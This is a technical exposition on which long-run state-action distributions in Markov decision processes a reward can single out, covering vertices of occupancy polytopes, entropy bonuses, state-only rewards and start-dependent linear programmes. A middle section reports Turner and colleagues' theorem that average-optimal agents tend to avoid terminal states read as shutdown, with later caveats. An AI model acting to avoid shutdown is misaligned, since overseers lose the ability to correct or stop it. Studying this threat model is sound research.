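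Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for discounted rewards, with random policies allowed. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that use only allowed actions, for some non-empty list of allowed actions in each state. To prove that every such set is expressible, they assign a reward of 0 to allowed actions and −1 to the rest. The condition holds if an optimal policy must be optimal from every starting state. Otherwise, an optimal policy may take any action in a state it never reaches.

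So no reward can encourage randomness for its own sake. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. With one state and three actions, the achievable distributions form a triangle, and the equal mix is its centre. The equal mix earns the mean of the three rewards, so it is optimal only if all three are equal, in which case every other mix is optimal too. The same argument holds for discounted and average rewards. In the actual game, the equal mix is useful because an opponent could exploit any other, but a fixed reward for each action cannot represent an opponent who adapts.

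Skalse and Abate call the question of a single target policy "rather trivial", since in their setting every deterministic stationary policy has a reward that expresses it. They mostly study whether a reward can rank all policies correctly. They argue that the order of the inferior policies matters because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment. This is a fair objection to treating a unique optimum as a full description of what a designer wants, but it doesn't affect which distributions can be unique optima.

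### From discounted to average rewards

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports finding no work on what average rewards can express, although the axioms of Bowling and colleagues cover them. The results for discounted rewards partly apply to average rewards.

The same geometric argument applies to discounted rewards. Discounted occupancies also form a polytope, defined by flow equations with an extra term for the starting state, and the discounted value is linear in them, so the unique optima are again exactly the vertices. Miura notes that under discounting every deterministic policy gives a vertex. With average rewards, however, a deterministic policy with several recurrent classes does not always give one.

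The table above shows what changes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The two settling policies each put weight (1 + γ)/2 on the pair they settle on, so they move towards (1,0) and (0,1). Always staying remains at (0.5,0.5), which is off the line between them for every γ below 1 but on it in the limit. With discounting, a reward of 1 for every "stay" makes always staying the unique optimum, because settling in one particular state may delay the reward by a step. With average rewards, that delay makes no difference, and all three policies tie.

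Skalse and Abate's condition on sets of policies does not carry over to average rewards. They note that under discounting, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. Under average rewards, a reward of 1 for every "stay" makes both settling policies optimal, since each switches at most once. The coin-flip policy mixes their actions equally in both states, but it averages only 1/2 because it keeps switching forever.

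For average rewards, there is still an exact condition stated in terms of distributions. A nonempty set of distributions is the complete set of optima for some reward exactly when it consists of all members of X that use only state-action pairs from some list B. To get such a set, give reward 1 to the pairs in B and 0 to the others. Conversely, take the optimal set of any reward, and let B be the list of pairs used by at least one distribution in that set. Averaging enough optimal distributions gives an optimal x that uses every pair in B. If y is a different member of X that uses only pairs in B, then x is a mixture of y and some other member of X, by the step behind the support test. Since x is optimal, y must be optimal too.

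The instruction "always move in the same direction", an example used by Abel and colleagues and also by Skalse and Abate, fails this condition on a grid whose edges wrap around. If always going right and always going up are both optimal from every starting square, B contains every move right and every move up, so a staircase route that alternates between the two is also optimal.

### Rewarding randomness

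For a target x that is not a vertex, the same condition gives the smallest set of distributions that can be optimal together with x. Any reward that makes x optimal also makes optimal every distribution whose support lies inside the support of x. A reward of 1 on the pairs that x uses and 0 on the rest creates no other ties. For a distribution on an edge of the triangle, the smallest possible tie is the whole edge. The coin-flip distribution uses all four pairs, so any reward that makes it optimal makes every distribution optimal.

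Adding a bonus for unpredictable actions removes these ties for a large class of targets. The usual measure is the action entropy. If an agent takes action a in state s with probability ρ(a|s), its entropy in that state is −Σₐ ρ(a|s) log ρ(a|s), which is zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Let y be a member of X with state distribution d and action probabilities ρ(a|s) = y(s,a)/d(s). With a weight τ > 0 on the entropy, the objective is

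F(y) = Σₛ,ₐ y(s,a) [r(s,a) − τ log ρ(a|s)].

The target is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy π that gives every action a positive probability and has a single recurrent class. Set the reward to r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s). Substituting this and writing y(s,a) as d(s)ρ(a|s) gives

F(y) = −τ Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ρ(a|s) log [ρ(a|s)/π(a|s)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists of action probabilities in state s. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and therefore

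Σₐ ρ(a|s) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)] ≤ Σₐ ρ(a|s) [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions with ρ(a|s) > 0. Equality requires ρ(a|s) = π(a|s) for every action. So F(y) is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if y chooses actions exactly as π does in every state it visits. In that case d is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain that π produces. The chain has only one recurrent class and hence only one stationary distribution, so y is the occupancy measure of π. No other member of X reaches 0.

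Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) give the general theory for unichain MDPs in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* and use it to analyse learning algorithms. They prove that the weighted sum of divergences in F is never negative, and deduce that the action-entropy term is concave in the occupancy measure.

For example, suppose the target policy in the stay-or-switch process switches with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. It then spends 3/4 of its time in state 1. With τ = 1 and natural logarithms, the rewards in state 1 are log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for staying and log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 for switching, and the rewards in state 2 are log 0.4 ≈ −0.916 for staying and log 0.6 ≈ −0.511 for switching.

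| Distribution | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in 1 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| Settle in 2 | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |
| Alternate | −1.060 | 0 | −1.060 |
| Coin flip | −0.815 | 0.693 | −0.122 |
| Target | −0.544 | 0.544 | 0 |

Without the bonus, this reward singles out settling in state 1, but adding the bonus makes the target the unique optimum. For the coin-flip distribution, the recipe gives all four pairs the same reward, so a reward of zero everywhere works equally well. The same is true of the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors, which the entropy term alone makes the unique optimum.

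This doesn't contradict the theorem about vertices, because the objective is no longer linear. The coin flip mixes the vertices with weights of one half for alternating and one quarter for each way of settling. Averaging the vertices' totals with those weights gives −0.815, but the coin flip scores −0.122. The proof that only vertices can be unique optima requires a mixture's total to equal the weighted average of its parts' totals, and here it is higher. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023), which allows separate weights for action entropy and state entropy, calls its reward policy-dependent. The reward for an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it, and no fixed list of numbers r(s,a) can express this.

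Neu and colleagues show that, with the bonus, the optimal policy in a unichain MDP weights each action by the exponential of a finite number that measures its advantage, so every action keeps a positive probability. A vertex that gives positive probability to a state with more than one action therefore cannot be optimal under any finite reward. If the reward singles out that vertex without the bonus, we can still bring the optimum as close to it as we like by making τ small enough.

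The recipe also needs a single recurrent class. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's process has two states and no choices, so action entropy is zero for every distribution. The recipe gives both states a reward of τ log 1 = 0, so every split of time between them ties. The entropy of the whole occupancy measure, −Σ x(s,a) log x(s,a), which Neu and colleagues also study, distinguishes the splits. With this bonus, the reward τ log x*(s,a) singles out any target x* whose entries are all positive, by the same inequality applied to all the entries together. For example, rewards of τ log 0.3 and τ log 0.7 single out the 30:70 split between the two states.

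## What changes when the reward can depend only on the state?

Many rewards depend on where the agent is but not on what it does there. A reward of this kind is a list of numbers r(s), one for each state, and its long-run average is

Σₛ,ₐ r(s) x(s,a) = Σₛ r(s) d(s).

Two occupancy measures with the same state distribution now earn the same average reward, so the relevant set is the state polytope D, which contains the state distribution of every member of X. D has fewer dimensions than X, and different points of X can map to the same point of D. Because the map from x to d is linear and every member of X is a mixture of X's finitely many vertices, every member of D is a mixture of those vertices' state distributions, so D is also a polytope. A state reward can therefore single out a state distribution exactly when that distribution is a vertex of D.

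Every vertex of D is the projection of at least one vertex of X. To see this, take a vertex d of D and let F be the set of points in X that project to d. If a point in F is a mixture of two points y and z in X, then d is the same mixture of their projections. Since d is a vertex, both projections must equal d, so y and z are also in F. F is a nonempty polytope, so it has a vertex, and by this argument that vertex is also a vertex of X.

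The converse fails because a vertex of X can map to a point in the interior of D or partway along an edge, and then no state reward singles it out. Several vertices of X can also map to the same vertex of D. For example, if two actions lead from a state to the same next state, a state reward can single out the time spent in each state but can't determine which of the two actions the agent uses.

Giving the reward r(s') for arriving in s', rather than for being there, does not remove this limitation. By flow balance, the agent arrives in each state as often as it occupies it, so the long-run average reward is still Σ r(s)d(s), even though the expected reward for a single step, Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) r(s'), depends on the action.

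### Alternation lands on the midpoint

In the stay-or-switch process, D is the segment of distributions with d(1) between 0 and 1. In terms of the frequencies u and v of staying in states 1 and 2,

d(1) = u + (1 − u − v)/2 = (1 + u − v)/2.

This projects the triangle X onto the segment. Settling in state 1 maps to d(1) = 1, settling in state 2 to d(1) = 0, and alternating to the midpoint, d(1) = 1/2.

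A reward for switching states singles out alternation, but a reward that depends only on the state can't. Under a state reward, alternating between the two states earns an average of (r(1) + r(2))/2. If r(1) and r(2) differ, the agent earns more by staying in the state with the higher reward, and if they are equal, every distribution earns the same average.

When the four action rewards were independent normal draws, alternation was optimal with probability 30.4%. If we instead draw only the state rewards r(1) and r(2) this way, settling in each state is optimal with probability one half, and alternation is optimal with probability zero. State rewards form a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of action rewards, and this subspace doesn't intersect the cone of rewards that single out alternation.

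### Which vertices survive

In Kallenberg's row of three states, the agent can remain in any state, so D is the whole triangle of distributions over the three states. Each vertex of D puts all the probability on one state and comes from remaining there. The other two vertices of X come from alternating between two neighbouring states, and they map to the midpoints of two sides of the triangle.

If we remove the option of staying in state 2, the agent can spend at most half its time there. D becomes a quadrilateral whose corners are staying in 1, staying in 3, alternating between 1 and 2, and alternating between 2 and 3. Each of the four vertices of the new X therefore corresponds to a corner of D. With rewards r(1) = 1, r(2) = 3 and r(3) = 0, alternating between 1 and 2 gives an average reward of 2, compared with 1.5 for alternating between 2 and 3, 1 for staying in 1, and 0 for staying in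 3.

This example also shows that the support test doesn't carry over from X to D. Alternating between states 1 and 2 gives a vertex of D, even though staying in 1 visits only some of the same states. The exact transition probabilities matter too. Suppose state 1 has three actions, which lead to state 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and otherwise stay in state 1, and state 2 always leads back to state 1. An action with probability p gives d(2) = p/(1 + p), so the three actions give 1/6, 1/3 and 4/9. All three give vertices of X, but in D the middle one lies between the other two. If the middle action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its d(2) becomes 9/19, about 0.47. That action then gives an endpoint of D, and the action with probability 0.8 gives a point between the endpoints.

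D can have far fewer vertices than X. In the process with ten states in which the agent can stay put or move anywhere, X has 1,112,083 vertices, each a cycle that spends equal time in every state it visits. The order of the visits doesn't affect d, so these cycles have only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different state distributions, one for each non-empty set of states. Only the ten that put all their weight on one state are vertices of D. If the agent has to move at every step, D has 45 vertices, one for each pair of states it can alternate between. The state distribution of a cycle through three states is then an equal mixture of the distributions for its three pairs of states, so it is not a vertex.

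The same kind of overlap occurs in Ortner's example of a degenerate case where the formulas for state distributions fail. In that example, all the policies concerned visit every state equally often.

### Recurrent state distributions and non-domination

The vertices of D appear under another name in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper asks what optimal policies have in common across many different rewards, and its rewards depend only on the state. It defines a recurrent state distribution as the long-run state distribution of a deterministic stationary policy from a given starting state s. Formally, it is

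lim (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = · | S₀ = s), as γ → 1,

where the dot stands for the whole list of states and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In a finite MDP this limit equals the ordinary long-run average. The set of all such distributions from s is RSD(s), and it is finite because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

A member of RSD(s) is non-dominated if some state reward gives it a strictly higher average than every other member. Turner and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Regan and Boutilier, which allows ties because it only requires a policy to be optimal for some reward in a given set. If that set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, every policy meets the earlier definition.

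The non-dominated distributions are the vertices of the polytope formed by all mixtures of RSD(s). If d earns strictly more than each of the finitely many other members under some reward, it also earns more than every mixture that gives them any weight, so it is an exposed point of the polytope and hence a vertex. Conversely, every vertex of a polytope is exposed, and the vertices of this one all belong to RSD(s). If the agent can get from any state to any other, this polytope is D, because the agent can reach the recurrent class behind any vertex of D with certainty from any starting state. In other MDPs the polytope may be only part of D, because some behaviours can't be reached from s.

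The main example in the paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can go to a terminal state that it can never leave, or pass through an intermediate state to a left-hand or a right-hand pair of states. In either pair, it can alternate between the two states. It can also stay in either state of the right-hand pair, but in only one state of the left-hand pair. This gives six recurrent state distributions. Alternating on the right is dominated, for the same reason as in the stay-or-switch process. Alternating on the left is not dominated, because it is the best way to collect a reward that is available only in the state where the agent can't stay. It earns half of that reward per step.

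Even with discounting, a reward that depends only on the state cannot single out alternation between the two right-hand states. Suppose the agent starts in one of them. The other state's share of the discounted weight is 0 if the agent stays put, γ if it crosses over at once and stays there, and γ/(1 + γ) if it alternates. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the share under alternation lies between the other two, so alternation's discounted state distribution is a mixture of the distributions from the other two policies.

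### Larger sets of distributions

Turner and colleagues use these definitions to compare two sets of recurrent state distributions, A and B. They prove that average-optimal policies, which achieve the highest average reward from every state, tend to end up in A rather than B if two conditions hold. First, some way of swapping states in pairs, possibly leaving some fixed, turns B into a subset of A. Second, the non-dominated distributions outside A and B do not visit any state that a member of A or B visits.

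Permuting a reward's values among the states gives a set of rewards. Here "tend to" means that, for every reward, at least as many rewards in this set make only A optimal as make only B optimal, where A or B counts as optimal if it contains an optimal distribution. If A also contains a non-dominated distribution outside the copy of B, then for at least one reward, strictly more of the permuted rewards make only A optimal than make only B optimal. The theorem extends to probability distributions over rewards, with each permuted distribution counted once.

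The proof exchanges the rewards of the swapped states. Suppose a reward makes some member of B optimal and no member of A. After the exchange, the copy of B inside A earns what B earned before, and B earns what its copy earned, which was less than the optimum. The other non-dominated distributions earn the same as before, since they visit none of the swapped states. So the new reward makes a member of A optimal and no member of B. The exchange keeps different rewards different, so A contains an optimal distribution for at least as many of the counted rewards as B does.

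Dominated distributions do not affect this comparison, because some non-dominated member of a finite set always attains the best average. If several members tie for the best, some small enough change to the reward makes one of them the unique best. That member is therefore non-dominated, and it was already tied for the best before the change.

As a corollary, if the agent can remain forever in one state but can also reach another such state with certainty, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the first. In the eight-state example, eight rewards give 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. One makes staying in the terminal state the only optimal behaviour, four make some other behaviour strictly better, and three give 1 only in states that the agent leaves for good, so all behaviours tie. Turner and colleagues interpret terminal states as shutdown and conclude that average-optimal agents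 tend to avoid shutdown.

That conclusion depends on weighting all permutations of a reward equally. The paper acknowledges that some permutations may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

The paper also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents usually can't observe the full state of their environment. Turner later went much further in a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theory. Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Turner objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

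Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* discusses policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up without ever aiming at the reward. Training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as a full bin.

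Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, because an agent that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, on the grounds that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

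This weakens any prediction about trained systems that is based only on which behaviours are optimal for most rewards. The problem doesn't arise in a small MDP with known transition probabilities, because we can compute an optimal policy directly. The geometry isn't affected, since whether a distribution is a vertex of D doesn't depend on how the agent is trained.

### A hub with infinitely many actions

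With finitely many actions, D is a polytope and all its vertices are exposed. Infinitely many actions can give D curved sides, even with only four states. Suppose one state is a hub and the other three are outer states, and the agent always returns to the hub from an outer state. At the hub, each action is a vector p = (p₁, p₂, p₃) of probabilities of moving to the outer states, and the agent may choose any p in a convex set K.

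The agent spends half its time at the hub. It spends the other half in the outer states, in proportion to the long-run average of its choices of p. Since K is convex, this average is also in K, so D consists of the distributions

(1/2, p₁/2, p₂/2, p₃/2) with p in K.

D is thus a copy of K at half the size. To make K a stadium like the one in the previous section, let (h,v) range over that stadium, where h is the horizontal coordinate and v is the height, and set

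p = (0.3 + 0.1h, 0.3 + 0.1v, 0.4 − 0.1h − 0.1v).

These probabilities are positive throughout the stadium and add up to 1. The formula slants the figure slightly, but extreme points stay extreme and exposed points stay exposed. For a state reward, the average is a constant plus

0.05 [(r(1) − r(3))h + (r(2) − r(3))v].

The point (1,1), where the top edge meets the right-hand arc, is a vertex of D. It corresponds to p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the state distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). It is optimal only if the coefficient of h is zero and the coefficient of v is nonnegative, which requires r(1) = r(3) and r(2) ≥ r(3). Every distribution on the top edge is then also optimal, so no state reward singles out this vertex. For example, if the reward is 1 in outer state 2 and 0 elsewhere, every distribution on the edge from p = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has average reward 0.2. By symmetry,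 no state reward singles out any of the other three points where a straight side meets an arc.

Replacing each arc with 100 straight edges of equal length shows how the failure arises. K is then a polygon, and finitely many actions at the hub, one for each corner, can produce it. The point (1,1) is an exposed corner, and the pairs of coefficients that single it out, drawn as directions in the plane, span an angle of 0.9 degrees. With 1,000 edges per arc the angle is 0.09 degrees, and with the original arcs it is zero.

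A reward that depends on the action does single out the vertex. Let p* = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and let choosing p at the hub pay

r(hub,p) = −[(p₁ − p₁*)² + (p₂ − p₂*)² + (p₃ − p₃*)²],

with a reward of 0 in the outer states. The average reward is at most zero, and it is zero only if the share of hub visits at which p is more than any given distance from p* tends to zero. The long-run state distribution is then the one that belongs to p*. The same reward works for any other target in K, including points in the middle. Those are not vertices of D, but always choosing the same action still gives an extreme point of the set of occupancy measures, as alternation does in the stay-or-switch process.

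### Testing a given distribution

Back in a finite MDP, suppose we have a state distribution d* and want to know whether some state reward singles it out. Listing the vertices of D may take too long, but one linear programme is enough. Draw a number c(s) for each state at random from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution. Then look for two members y and w of X, with state distributions d_y and d_w, that

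maximise Σₛ c(s) [d_y(s) − d_w(s)]

subject to d_y(s) + d_w(s) = 2d*(s) for every state s.

The constraint makes d* the midpoint of d_y and d_w. If no y and w satisfy the constraint, d* is not in D and the agent can't achieve it. Otherwise the maximum is at least zero, because y and w may be equal.

- If the maximum is positive, d_y and d_w are different. Then d* is a mixture of two other members of D, so it is not a vertex.
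- If the maximum is zero, d* is a vertex with probability 1. If it were not, it would be the midpoint of two different distributions, and a random c gives these different scores with probability 1. With the higher-scoring one as d_y, the objective would be positive.

In the second case, the programme also provides a reward that singles out d*. Solving a linear programme gives a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the maximum would change if we relaxed that constraint slightly. Let q(s) be the multiplier for the constraint on state s, and set r(s) = −q(s). When the maximum is zero, linear programming duality implies that d* is optimal for both the reward r + c and the reward r − c. For any d in D, the two inequalities combine to give

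Σₛ r(s) [d*(s) − d(s)] ≥ |Σₛ c(s) [d*(s) − d(s)]|.

There are finitely many other vertices d of D and c was random, so with probability 1 the right side is positive for all of them. Then d* has strictly higher reward than every other vertex, so r singles it out.

In the stay-or-switch process with c = (0.3, 0.8), the programme's maximum for the midpoint d* = (1/2, 1/2) is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, reached when y settles in state 2 and w settles in state 1. For d* = (1,0), both y and w must settle in state 1, so the maximum is zero, and the reward r = (0.5, 0) satisfies the inequality. For the ten-state process with more than a million cycles, the programme has 200 variables and 32 equations.

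## What changes when the starting state matters?

The flow equations that define X do not include the agent's starting state. If the agent may start anywhere, it can achieve every point of X. But from a given start, it may be unable to reach the recurrent class that the reward favours. Leaving out the start is harmless only if the agent can reach with certainty whichever class the reward favours.

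An MDP is weakly communicating if its states split into one group in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and another whose states are transient under every policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that every unichain MDP is weakly communicating. The stay-or-switch process is also weakly communicating, although it is multichain.

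Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that in a weakly communicating MDP, X is exactly the set of achievable long-run frequencies from any start. Their proof uses the fact that the best average reward in such an MDP is the same from every start. If a point were achievable from one start but not from another, some reward would have a higher best average from the first start than from the second. The same points are therefore achievable from every start, and since every x in X is achievable from some start, it is achievable from all of them.

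There is also a direct way to achieve x, which *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) uses for MDPs in which every state can be reached from every other. We write x as a mixture of vertices, draw one vertex at random with the mixture's weights, steer into its recurrent class and stay there. Reaching the class takes finitely many steps, so it doesn't affect long-run averages.

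Such a policy has to remember the draw, and sometimes no stationary policy works. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that random stationary policies achieve every interior point of X and deterministic ones achieve the vertices, but other boundary points may need a policy that changes over time. One such point is the equal split between settling in state 1 and settling in state 2. Tossing a coin at the start achieves this split in expectation, but each run then spends nearly all its time in one state. If the policy instead alternates between the states in ever longer blocks, the frequencies within a single run converge to one half each. For any point of X, they construct a policy whose frequencies converge to it with probability 1. The probability that these frequencies are off by ε or more after t steps is at most c₀exp(−c₁ε²t), for some positive constants c₀ and c₁.

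### The achievable set from a fixed start

For other MDPs we need a smaller set. Let β(s) be the probability that the agent starts in state s, and let X(β) be the set of limit points of its long-run frequencies under any policy. By Derman's theorem, every such point is a mixture of the long-run frequencies that deterministic policies produce from the same starting distribution. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, proves this by contradiction. If a limit point lay outside the set of mixtures, some reward would give it a higher average than every deterministic policy, which is impossible because some deterministic policy is optimal for any reward.

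Hordijk and Kallenberg strengthened the theorem by showing that every mixture of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures is the limit of the frequencies under some policy that uses only the current state and a clock. X(β) is therefore the set of all these mixtures, which is the convex hull of the measures. The clock policy is built from an imaginary agent that draws a deterministic policy at random before the first step and follows it forever. At step t in state s, the clock policy takes each action with the probability that the agent would take it, given that the agent is in s at that step. The policy and the agent then have the same state-action probabilities at every step.

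X(β) is therefore a polytope, and the earlier argument applies to it unchanged. From the start β, a reward can single out exactly those distributions that are vertices of X(β). Each vertex comes from a deterministic policy, but the policy may now have several recurrent classes. Each class on its own gives a vertex of X, so a vertex of X(β) is either a vertex of X or a mixture of several, in proportions that depend on β and on the transitions made before reaching a recurrent class.

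Some deterministic policies do not give a vertex of X(β). Kallenberg gives an example with three equally likely starting states. From state 1 the agent can go to state 2 or state 3. In state 2 it can stay or go to state 1, and it can never leave state 3.

| In state 1 | In state 2 | Long-run shares of states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to 3 | Go to 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Go to 2 | Stay | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Go to 2 | Go to 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
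| Go to 3 | Stay | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |

The last row is halfway between the first two, so X(β) is a triangle with the first three rows as its corners.

Stationary policies, including random ones, reach only two segments and one point of this triangle, and nothing in its interior. If the agent sometimes goes from state 1 to state 3 and sometimes leaves state 2, it eventually stays in state 3 forever, which gives the first row. The other stationary policies either always stay in state 2, which gives the segment between the second and fourth rows, or always go from state 1 to state 2, which gives the segment between the second and third rows.

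### When chance chooses the recurrent class

Suppose an agent starts at a fork and moves into one of two rooms, A and B, which it can never leave. In either room it can work or rest. It spends only one step at the fork, so X is a tetrahedron whose four vertices are working in A, resting in A, working in B and resting in B.

First let the fork have a single action, which leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. Under every policy the expected share of time in A is 0.6, so X(β) is the slice of the tetrahedron where

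x(A,work) + x(A,rest) = 0.6.

The slice is a rectangle whose corners are the points where it cuts four edges of the tetrahedron. A reward of 1 for working and 0 for resting singles out the corner with x(A,work) = 0.6 and x(B,work) = 0.4, so the unique optimum from the fork is spread over two recurrent classes. This corner is a vertex of X(β) but not of X, because in X it is a mixture of working in A and working in B. If the agent could choose its starting state, working in A and working in B would be tied under this reward, and no other reward could single out the mixture.

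The same corner is the unique optimum for every reward with r(A,work) > r(A,rest) and r(B,work) > r(B,rest). Differences in reward between the rooms don't matter because the agent can't choose its room. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each corner is optimal with probability 1/4.

If the fork has a second action, which leads to A with probability only 0.3, X(β) becomes the part of the tetrahedron where A's share is between 0.3 and 0.6. It has eight vertices, one for each deterministic policy, and still none of them is a vertex of X. To single out the earlier corner, the reward must now also satisfy r(A,work) > r(B,work), so that the agent prefers the first action at the fork. Working in both rooms gives one vertex for each action at the fork. These two vertices have the same support, so the support test for vertices of X fails for X(β).

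If the two actions at the fork instead lead to A and B with certainty, X(β) is the whole tetrahedron. The MDP is not weakly communicating, since the agent can't get from one room to the other, but from this start it can choose its recurrent class. By contrast, in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example with two states and no choices, X(β) is a single point for each β, so every reward singles it out, even one that is zero everywhere.

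The 60:40 split is an average over many runs and does not occur in any single run. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2011) illustrates the difference with a file server that gives a user 2,000 kB/s with probability 20% and 20 kB/s otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, but a user may care more about the chance of a fast connection. A linear reward for the long-run distribution depends only on the expected value.

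### A linear programme that knows the start

The larger programme of Denardo and Fox adds a variable y(s,a) ≥ 0 for each state-action pair. It maximises the same average reward, Σ r(s,a)x(s,a), and keeps the flow-balance equations for x, but it replaces the requirement that x sums to one with an equation for every state s':

Σₐ x(s',a) + Σₐ y(s',a) = β(s') + Σₛ,ₐ y(s,a) P(s'|s,a).

We can think of the agent as travelling for a while and then settling. Then y(s,a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s while travelling, and d(s) = Σₐ x(s,a) is the probability that it settles in s. The right side of the equation is the expected number of times the travelling agent is in s', whether it started or arrived there. The left side is the same number, split by whether the agent then settles or keeps travelling. *MultiGain* (2015), a paper on a software tool for MDPs with several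 average rewards, similarly uses y to determine the probabilities of reaching the recurrent classes.

Summing these equations over all states gives Σ x(s,a) = 1, so the old requirement still holds. At the fork with one action, the agent travels for one step, so y(fork) = 1. The equations for the rooms then give A a share of 0.6 and B a share of 0.4, as they should.

Hordijk and Kallenberg proved that the x-parts of the solutions make up exactly X(β). Kallenberg later learned that Arthur Veinott already knew this in 1973.

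### Two actions in one state

A solution at a vertex of the larger programme may use two actions in the same state. In Kallenberg's three-state example, states 1 and 2 have one action each, which leads to state 3. From state 3, the agent can go to state 1 or state 2. The rewards are 1 in state 1, 2 in state 2, 4 for going from 3 to 1, and 3 for going from 3 to 2. The starting probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

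An optimal vertex of the programme gives all four state-action pairs a frequency of 1/4 and sets every y to zero. Kallenberg points out that the corresponding policy is random, since it uses both actions in state 3. This may look like a reward that favours a random policy over all deterministic ones, but comparing the two cycles rules that out:

| Distribution | x(1) | x(2) | x(3→1) | x(3→2) | Average reward |
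|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle through 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
| Cycle through 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 |
| Kallenberg's solution | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |

The x-part of the solution is the midpoint of the two cycles. Every policy keeps returning to state 3, so the MDP is unichain and X(β) = X. This set is the segment between the two cycles, and the midpoint is not one of its vertices, so no reward singles out the random policy.

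The pair (x,y) is still a vertex of the larger programme because the starting probabilities β happen to equal the midpoint's state distribution. If (x,y) were a mixture of two other solutions, both would have y = 0, since y can't be negative. Their state distributions would then equal β, which fixes x(1) and x(2) at 1/4 and, by flow balance, x for each action in state 3 at 1/4 too. Both solutions would therefore equal (x,y).

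If we instead start in each state with probability 1/3, the coincidence disappears. The same x now requires y(1) and y(2) to be at least 1/12, so we can shift a little weight from one cycle to the other, in either direction, and adjust y(1) and y(2) to compensate. This means no solution with this x is a vertex any more, although x and its average reward haven't changed.

The larger programme can therefore have vertices whose x-part is not a vertex of X(β), just as some vertices of X project to points of D that are not vertices. Kallenberg's monograph proves that every deterministic policy corresponds to a vertex of the larger programme if every state has a positive starting probability. This includes the policy in the last row of the triangle example, which lies halfway along a side. If a reward has a unique optimal x, every optimal solution has that x as its x-part, so none of this affects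 which x the reward singles out.

### Reaching a target with one switch

The clock policy achieves any given target x in X(β), but Kallenberg's algorithm for finding it starts by listing every deterministic policy, and Kallenberg calls the number of calculations prohibitive. Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, construct a much simpler policy with very little computation. The agent follows one stationary policy at first, switches to a second at a random time, and never switches back.

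We can read a policy of this form off a solution (x,y) of the larger programme. Write y(s) for Σₐ y(s,a).

1. On arriving in state s, the agent settles with probability d(s)/(d(s) + y(s)).
2. If it does not settle, it takes action a with probability y(s,a)/y(s), and applies the first rule again in the next state.
3. After settling, it takes action a in each state s with probability x(s,a)/d(s) forever.

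The agent settles in each state s with probability d(s), by the equation for y. It can't travel forever, because under that equation no probability flows into a set of states where the agent would neither settle nor leave. After the agent settles, flow balance keeps the distribution of its state at d, so the expected long-run frequencies equal x.

Another of Kallenberg's examples shows why the switch is needed. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3, the agent can never leave state 2, and in state 3 it can stay or go to state 2. The agent starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16, and the target is to spend half the time in state 2 and half in state 3. A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with any positive probability eventually spends all its time in state 2. One that never leaves state 3 spends, on average, at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16 of its time in state 2. So no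 stationary policy gets closer to half than 7/16.

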